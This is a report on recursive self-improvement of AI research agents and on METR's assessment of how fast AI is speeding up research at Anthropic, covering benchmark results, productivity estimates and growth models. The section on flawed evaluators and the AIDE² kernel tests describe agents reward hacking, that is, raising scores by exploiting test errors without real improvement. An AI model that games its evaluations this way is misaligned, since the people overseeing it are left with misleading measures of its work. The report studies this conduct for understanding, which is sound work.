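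An experiment in *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) compares an improver that can edit itself with a frozen one, using a stronger starting agent. On a task called Combat, the agent's original harness scored 0.751. The frozen improver raised this to 1.207, and the editable one raised it to 1.326. The frozen improver therefore achieved about four fifths of the editable one's gain. In the benchmark's main experiment, the hyperagent was free to edit everything but kept no changes to its own improver. When the set-up explicitly allowed the improver to evolve, changes to it made up 20% to 45% of all the changes kept.

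### AIDE²

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-improvement on agents that do AI research. Their system, AIDE², built at the company Weco AI, has two nested loops. A research agent in the inner loop edits code to raise a score, while another in the outer loop edits the inner agent's code.

The inner agent began as a simplified version of AIDE, the agent whose search strategy Meta's researchers had replaced in their experiments. It used greedy search. The outer agent, which Weco's staff had developed over two years, was the one the company uses in its products.

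In each round, the outer agent read the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrote the best one. The new version worked on tasks that included training models, solving programming problems and improving other AI harnesses. It had a fixed dollar budget for each task, which covered both its language model and running its code. It could see a public score while it worked, but its grade depended on private data it never saw. The system kept a rewrite only if it had the highest grade so far. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer agent and Gemini 3 Flash the inner one throughout, so a better model can't explain the gains.

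In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, five of them in the first half of the run. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's human-built agent. Two other complete runs produced two and four improvements.

Picking the highest of many noisy grades tends to exaggerate progress, so Srikanth and colleagues also ran the agents on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. They tested the best versions from steps 47 and 85. The step 85 version was the final one.

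| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both improved agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark. The final agent is clearly better than the human-built agent at programming contests. The two perform equally well on FML-bench, and their difference on MLE-bench is about as large as its standard error. The weather result is striking because none of the tasks used for selection resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent. Except on ALE-Bench, essentially all of the improvement had occurred by step 47.

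Most of the changes concerned planning and memory. The final agent can draft solutions in five styles, including a cautious one and an aggressive rewrite. It usually chooses between them with the same kind of formula as Monte Carlo tree search. Every five steps, it also develops its best solution in a different style, which gives a stalled search a new direction without discarding what it has found.

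The starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts. In some runs, the prompts outgrew the model's context window and the run ended early. The final agent gets a short summary of earlier attempts instead, plus a reminder of up to three recurring errors if at least 15% of its attempts crash. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark, which allows more attempts on a fixed budget.

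Nobody knows how much each change contributed. One was a rule meant to avoid picking solutions with lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed it on the benchmark runs, it never changed which solution the agent picked. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one case failed, so some of the rise in the grade may have come from more reliable measurement. This wouldn't explain the gains on the four outside benchmarks.

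The final harness also helped other models. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting one. On MLE-bench the gains were smaller, and Fable 5 did about equally well in both harnesses.

### The ignition test

Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run, so the run shows that an AI system can design better research agents, but not that those agents are better at designing their successors. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether they are in a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test.

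The step-47 agent and the human-built agent each had 50 rounds to improve the step-47 agent by rewriting it. Each had three runs. The final grades averaged 0.780 when the step-47 agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-built agent did.

On average, the improved agent did not reach a higher final grade, but Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. The step-47 agent came close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, so it may improve faster. With three runs for each agent, the difference could also be due to chance.

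Both averages are close to the original run's 0.778. Gemini 3 Flash may be unable to score much higher on these tasks in any harness. If so, even a much better improver would finish with about the same score, and speed would be the more useful comparison. The test also didn't try the starting agent as an improver, so it doesn't show whether the step-47 agent is better at rewriting agents than the version it came from.

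More runs would help, but each run needs dozens of rewrites, and each working rewrite must be tested on the whole set of tasks. Srikanth and colleagues describe a conclusive test as prohibitively expensive.

### Five rounds with an updated improver

In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage. Their system can write training data, edit the harness or train the weights, and the improver decides which to do and in what order. After each round, another part of the system reviews what worked and revises the improver's instructions. One mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all these roles.

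The first round raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. The researchers then ran the original improver and a revised one on the resulting system, giving each the same budget. The original added 4.9 points, and the revised one added 7.2. The revised improver did better on all four benchmarks, which covered coding, command-line work, science and mathematics. It therefore passed the equal-budget test for one round, but Tan and colleagues keep a separate budget for revising the improver, so the comparison may leave out the resources used for the revision.

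Both versions continued for five rounds. The total gain was 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without. The revised improver was still ahead in the fifth round, when it added 1.4 points and the original added 0.7.

Gains shrank in both cases. From the second round to the fifth, each gain was on average about 0.58 times the one before with revisions, and 0.52 times without. These ratios correspond to $k$ in Yudkowsky's compiler example, and both are well below 1. If they stayed the same, the totals would level off at about 28 points with revisions and 21.5 without, so a better improver raised the limit considerably but did not come close to removing it.

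The gains may have shrunk partly because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. This limit is more of a problem in a second experiment, in which six frontier models edited only their own harnesses. Their average score on Terminal-Bench rose by 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points over three rounds, from 80.0% to 91.3%, which left little room for further improvement.

*RSIFlow* (2026) also reports that later improvers do better than earlier ones when they work on the same starting agent. It separately compares three language models as the improver. One raised a coding score by 12.8% between the third and fifth rounds, while the other two raised it by 6.1% and 4.3%, so the quality of the underlying model seems to matter a lot.

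### Agents that improve model training

Two other systems work on the training of models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

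AlphaEvolve can run on the Gemini models it helps to train, so this is a feedback loop, but a weak one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in training a GPT-2-level model. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about four days of progress. The saving also makes the next model cheaper to train, but not necessarily better at finding further savings.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) gave agents a larger part of the work. Their system post-trained NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model over four rounds and several weeks. The model had to work out the hidden rules in logic puzzles for a public competition.

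In each round, eight agents started from the same code. One reran the standard recipe to measure how much results varied by chance, and each of the others tried a different change, such as a new data mixture. The agents kept no memory between rounds. Instead, another agent compared their results and revised a shared search policy, which listed the best settings so far, directions to explore and dead ends to avoid. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, but unnoticed variation accumulated until they could no longer tell which changes had helped.

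| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model placed eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human score of 0.87. The result shows that agents can carry out post-training at this scale without further help once people have prepared the code. It provides little evidence about whether improvements compound, because the improved Nemotron model did not go on to do the research itself. The leaderboard gains were also no larger in later rounds, at 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01.

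### How agents exploit a flawed evaluator

In the first two rounds, the internal score rose by 0.05 and the leaderboard score by 0.04, so the internal test was a good guide to leaderboard performance. The test's flaws became clear in the third round, when the agents raised the internal score by another 0.09 but the leaderboard score by only 0.01.

The agents had concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness, and raised its internal score on these from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. This hardly raised its leaderboard score. When the agents later gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not.

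This can happen without any agent intending to cheat. A score reflects real quality plus the test's errors, and a search keeps changes that raise either one. Early on, improving quality is often the easiest way to raise the score. Once those gains run out, more of the changes that raise the score exploit the test's errors. A stronger search agent will find both kinds of change faster.

A useless change can do more damage when the agent is rewriting itself than when it is editing a training script, where the effect is limited to that script. If the system accepts a useless rewrite of the agent, every later version starts from it.

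In the fourth round, the system stopped maximising the internal score and looked for changes that would help on the leaderboard, even if they lowered the internal score. Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But part of the change came from people, whose fixed rules already required the system to favour the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between them. Without the leaderboard as a second measure, the system could not have detected that its internal score of 0.93 was misleading.

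AIDE² shows how much difference such a measure can make. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version so far on the public score, so a system that relied on that score would have accepted them. Some may have been real improvements that did badly on the private data by chance, but many would probably have led the search in the wrong direction.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the improved agents were more likely to exploit flawed tests themselves. The agents wrote faster versions of routines for graphics chips and were scored on the speedup in an isolated test. The researchers then put the routines into real training code. They counted a case as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose, if the routine crashed there or kept less than half of its speedup. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to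 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With only 38 cases, the fall from the starting agent to the final one is moderate evidence that reward hacking declined, and the final agent's lead over the human-built one is about three cases.

A test gradually stops being independent if a system keeps using it to choose changes. The Amazon system checked the leaderboard in every round, so its later scores there may be slightly too high. The private grades in AIDE² had the same problem, so the four outside benchmarks are better evidence.

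The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that an agent can only become as good as the test that scores it. Even a sound evaluator stops being useful once every new version passes all the tests, because the scores can no longer guide the search. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a method meant to let agents keep improving after that happens. One approach is to develop the tests alongside the agents. But scores from different rounds are then no longer comparable, so researchers would still need a fixed set of hidden tasks, hard enough for the later agents, to find out whether each improver was better than the last.

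## Are gains already feeding back inside AI companies?

AI companies use their models on the whole process that produces the next model. Researchers who test self-improving agents can rerun an experiment with one part changed, but nobody can rerun a year of a company's research without AI. The evidence therefore has to come from records of how fast the models improve and what they do. Anthropic has released more of these records than its competitors.

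### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to extracts quoted by thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

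The main result comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR equates the past year's progress with the progress made in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

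Models that the public can't use contribute to that figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then kept improving at the old pace.

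Based on the index and other evidence, most of METR's team think that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. Some members disagreed. In a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explains why it had reason to expect a smaller speed-up. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and progress depends on growth in computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow a lot.

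The estimate may be too high, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated how much a new model can do in practice.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute growth was the most obvious explanation other than AI use, but a company can also speed up by hiring, running more experiments or happening to have more good ideas than usual. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

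Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress across the field had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI does none of the research.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, so the effect of AI on the pace of research is smaller than a factor of 1.9. If the old rate is 1, the new rate is 1.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that contribution the rate would be 1.18, so the additional use of AI since October 2025 makes research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 divided by 1.18). The total effect of AI is somewhat larger, since Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude before then.

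In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this, according to Benzinga (2026). METR reviewed the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's figure of about 2 compares it with Anthropic's own past pace. Both could therefore be roughly right about the numbers, although METR had seen the private evidence and still thought the public report understated the acceleration.

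### What Anthropic withheld

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its general conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

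The redactions therefore affect some conclusions much more than others. Outside readers can see the trend on the index and judge how well the 1.9 fits it. They have to take the 80% largely on trust, because it depends on causes that Anthropic chose to hide. The same applies to METR's finding that nothing it saw was likely to hold back further progress in the next 12 months. METR is unsure of that finding and changed its mind several times as more data arrived.

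Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence fits several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which gives readers some reason to trust its judgement, but it receives access and free model use from the companies it assesses.

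### How much of the work does Claude do?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership puts the share above 90% when counting scripts and experimental code. These shares only measure who wrote the code, and an engineer may still have decided what it should do and checked the result.

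Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. It uses a six-level scale proposed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude had not reached AL5 in any area measured.

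IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of AI involvement. If Claude models tend to overrate work by other Claude models, the 26% figure will be too high, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI's work.

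The rise from 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the change behind it, because the figure counts only the tasks past a threshold. Suppose the amount of the work Claude can do varies across tasks and follows a bell curve. Moving the curve by 1.7 standard deviations raises the share of tasks past the threshold from 1% to 26%. Moving it by the same amount again would raise the share to about 85%. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Under this assumption, that could happen without any acceleration in Claude's abilities.

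The 26% can also explain only a limited speedup. If it corresponds to about a quarter of people's working time, and Claude's leadership cut that time to zero, the work as a whole would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real gain would be smaller because supervision takes time too. Any larger speedup has to come mostly from work in which Claude assists people, which agrees with what METR heard at Anthropic, though METR did see signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

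Other companies have published less. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's models is built by the one before it, though not yet automatically. Neither statement indicates how much faster the next model arrives.

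### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what it might mean for research, using a standard economic formula:

$$\text{research output} = C^{\alpha} \times N^{1-\alpha}$$

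Here $C$ is the amount of code, $N$ is the amount of everything else (thinking, reading results, talking to colleagues), and $\alpha$ is the weight of code in the total. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. If AI leaves $N$ unchanged, eight times as much code multiplies output by $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, but Kwa found that changing it hardly affects the estimated gain in output. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would shift their time away from coding and spend 17% of it there. To have written eight times as much code, they would need coding to have become about 23 times faster, and their output would be 2.7 times as high. If code can easily replace other work, they would shift towards coding and spend 83% of their time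 on it. Coding would then need to be only 4.8 times faster, and output would be 2.9 times as high.

The answer does depend on whether a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be, since AI may write more lines for the same purpose. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that developers' completed work contained somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value.

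When code takes less effort to write, people also write code they would once have done without. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic, which cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, and they probably contributed even less to developing the next model.

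Research also needs computing power, and Kwa cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research is roughly (labour)$^{0.55}$ × (computing power)$^{0.45}$. The table shows the effect of the eightfold increase under both formulas, with computing power held constant. The last row uses discounts suggested by Nate Rush, a more sceptical commenter on Kwa's draft, who assumed that AI code is 1.5 times as long and that, after correcting for length, half of what remains has very little value.

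| Lines that count | Increase in useful code | Output per researcher | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 8.0 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Discounted for length | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Discounted for length and low value | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5, which gives a 1.7-fold rise in the pace of research, close to the 1.6 implied by METR's figures for October. This agreement only weakly supports either number, because the code figures are from several months earlier and both exponents are little better than informed guesses. The calculation does show that the amount of code can rise eightfold while the pace of research less than doubles.

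### What staff report about their own productivity

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, users of the strongest internal model estimated producing around 12 times as much, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

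Taken literally, a factor of four is a very strong claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one literal reading, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, without AI, could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers an effect that large very unlikely. Anthropic also expected the true effect in March to be somewhat below four.

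The answers from October fit even less well with the measured pace. By Greenblatt's formula, staff who were 12 times as productive would make research almost four times as fast, while a pace of 1.9 requires them to be only about 3.2 times as productive. Delay could explain some of the gap, because a model that finished training in September benefited little from tools that staff first used in October. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into answering informal questions on Slack, and one person can speed up a great deal without the whole company doing so.

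In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) ran another trial with later tools and estimated a speedup of only 4% for 47 newly recruited developers, with a confidence interval that included zero. That trial probably missed much of the benefit, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

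Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave different estimates of AI's benefit depending on whether they were asked about speed or value. They said AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They therefore expected the gain to keep growing but at a slower percentage rate, the opposite of what one would expect if the gains were compounding strongly.

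### Faster execution or better search?

In the four-factor product used earlier, faster execution raises the number of trials per month, while the four capabilities mostly raise the other factors. A doubled pace of research could come from faster execution or from gains in those capabilities.

Most of the public evidence points to faster execution. One Anthropic employee says that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Kwa notes that in April Anthropic described the acceleration as concentrated in engineering, not research judgement.

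In one case from Anthropic's records, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when such work would normally take two to three days. Testing settings one at a time is a slow way to search, so most of the saving probably came from how quickly Claude ran each test.

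There are also a few signs of better search, such as the higher share of research sessions in which a judge preferred the model's next step to a researcher's. But nobody has linked that improvement to the rate at which Anthropic's models gain on the index. That would require Anthropic to report how many experiments it runs for each improvement it adopts. If that ratio fell while the problems stayed equally hard, its search would be getting better. If the ratio stayed the same while the total number of experiments doubled, the gain would be in execution. To trace an improvement in search to one of the four capabilities, Anthropic would also need to measure how often agents repeat a known failure and how well they predict results before a run.

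Faster execution can compound to some extent, because a better model may write and debug its successor's training code even faster. The gain ends once coding takes almost none of the researchers' time. Under Kwa's first formula, doubling the amount of code again would raise a researcher's output by another 41%, but when the two kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other, each doubling adds less than the one before.

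### A one-time speedup or compounding?

Claude helped build models that are now helping to build the next ones, so some feedback exists. It may keep speeding up progress, or it may have produced only a one-time speedup.

Progress could follow several paths and still average 1.9 times the old rate over one year. In the table, one unit is the progress Anthropic used to make in a year.

| How the rate changed after October 2025 | Rate in October 2026 | Progress in the following year |
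|---|---|---|
| It jumped to 1.9 and stayed there | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| It rose by the same amount every month | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| It rose by the same percentage every month | 3.2 | 6.1 |

METR's central estimate for October, about 2, fits the first path best, but its confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 also includes the second and comes close to the third. Another year of data should make the paths much easier to tell apart. A result near 1.9 would suggest a one-time speedup, while a result of 4 or more would be hard to explain that way. A result of 2.5 would be weak evidence either way, because it lies within the current confidence interval.

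A higher rate of progress would not by itself show that better models were speeding up the work. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in late November 2026, and it could use the money to buy chips and hire researchers, which would raise the rate without any help from better models. Nor would a lower rate show that the feedback had weakened. Dario Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, and if Anthropic did so, progress could slow while the feedback stayed just as strong.

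The most direct evidence would come from an experiment inside Anthropic. The company could give similar research teams the same chips and starting code, let some use last year's model and others this year's, and compare how much each team improved a model by the end. This is the equal-budget test with human researchers taking part. Repeating it for each new generation of models would show whether the benefit of having the newer model was growing or shrinking.

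## What could stop the gains from compounding?

Each new model may be a better researcher than the last, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Whether the gains compound depends on which of these effects is stronger. A single equation describes the balance:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is capability, $t$ is time, and $\beta$ is the strength of diminishing returns after accounting for the help a more capable system gives to research. The left side is the rate at which capability grows. The table covers three values of $\beta$, each starting from $A = 1$.

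| $\beta$ | Solution | $t = 1$ | $t = 1.5$ | $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $(1 + t/2)^2$ | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0 | $e^t$ | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| −0.5 | $1/(1 - t/2)^2$ | 4 | 16 | infinity |

When $\beta$ is 0.5, capability never stops growing and reaches 36 by $t = 10$, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. When $\beta$ is 0, rising difficulty and rising ability cancel out, so capability doubles at regular intervals. When $\beta$ is −0.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, and capability becomes infinite at $t = 2$. In a real system, chips, electricity or the length of an experiment would limit growth long before then.

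*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as improvements take more work. If the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but three times as much research gets done each month, it will arrive in two thirds of the time.

### How large are the returns to AI research?

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, would at least double the quality of the algorithms. Suppose AI systems do all the research. If doubling the effort makes the algorithms twice as good, the same chips can then do twice as much research, which is enough to produce the next doubling. If it makes them only 1.5 times as good, the effort then rises only 1.5-fold, the next improvement is about 1.27-fold, and the gains fade.

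Past estimates don't settle whether the quality would more than double, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance it would. Tom Davidson of Forethought modelled this feedback and the limits that would eventually end it. In March 2025, he estimated that automating AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and could compress as many as ten.

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into three parts. One is the return to research, which is how much algorithms improve as research effort grows. Another is how much research effort grows when models become more capable. The last is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. Progress accelerates without outside help if

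$$\text{return to research} \times \text{response of effort to capability} \times \text{response of capability to algorithms} > 1$$

They put the return to research at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To estimate how much better algorithms improve capability, they use Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, where tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points.

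The least certain part is how much research effort rises with capability. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate how large the rise would have to be for the gains to keep compounding. Tripling efficiency requires tripling research effort and adds 7 points of capability, so those 7 points must triple research effort again. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

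The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If Claude went from no help to making researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in March 2026, each point added 9% to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think four times is very likely too high. The estimate also covers only people's productivity, while research effort includes computing power. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research implies that a fourfold gain in labour raises the total only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

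But Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing, so the average may be lower than the most recent response. If each point's effect grew steadily from zero and averaged 9%, it would have reached about 18% by the end of the period, above the threshold.

The threshold also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows the same calculation for four of these estimates, again assuming that research effort triples every year.

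| Estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | What it covers | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | The main stage of training, at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3 times | The main stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the 9% is already enough. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery, $\beta$ in the growth equation is about 0.4 with threefold annual progress and about −0.1 with tenfold progress. Whether the gains fade or compound therefore depends on which estimate of past algorithmic progress is right. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would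 mean a lower return to research, and so a higher threshold.

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also draw on a working paper by Davidson and co-authors (2026), which gives the condition for acceleration when several inputs feed one another. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these produce better models. With threefold algorithmic progress and 9% per point, the algorithmic loop contributes about 0.6 of the 1 needed for acceleration, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4.

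80,000 Hours considers the evidence stronger for the chip loop than for the algorithmic one. Frontier companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Over the longer run, each doubling of investment in chips has yielded about five times as much computing power. But this loop is slower because factories and power plants take years to build, and opponents can block it. In the United States, local opposition led to at least 20 data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

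### Can researchers replace computing power?

The most common objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. A company could have a million AI researchers and still have to wait for the chips needed to test their ideas.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, and a company that wants to minimise its costs responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. With equal weights on the two inputs, a standard formula for research effort is

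$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{KL}$. The table shows what happens to research effort when the number of researchers grows and compute stays at its starting level.

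| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the effort | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. An intelligence explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible.

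The study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the study measured how far the companies shifted towards computing power. The estimate was 2.58, which means that companies can easily replace one with the other.

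Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As frontier models grow, experiments close to the frontier need more computing power. If the price of compute halves while frontier models use ten times as much of it, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much as before. On this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model behind the estimate does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

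The two results disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Spending shifted away from wages in both cases. This suggests that compute is replacing people if it is getting cheaper, but that companies can't do without frontier experiments if they are getting more expensive.

Both estimates are weakly supported. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages are estimated from job postings. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, holding training compute constant in the second specification also holds research compute constant. The estimate of −0.10 therefore reflects only how headcounts moved with relative prices, which makes it weak evidence that computing power is a hard limit.

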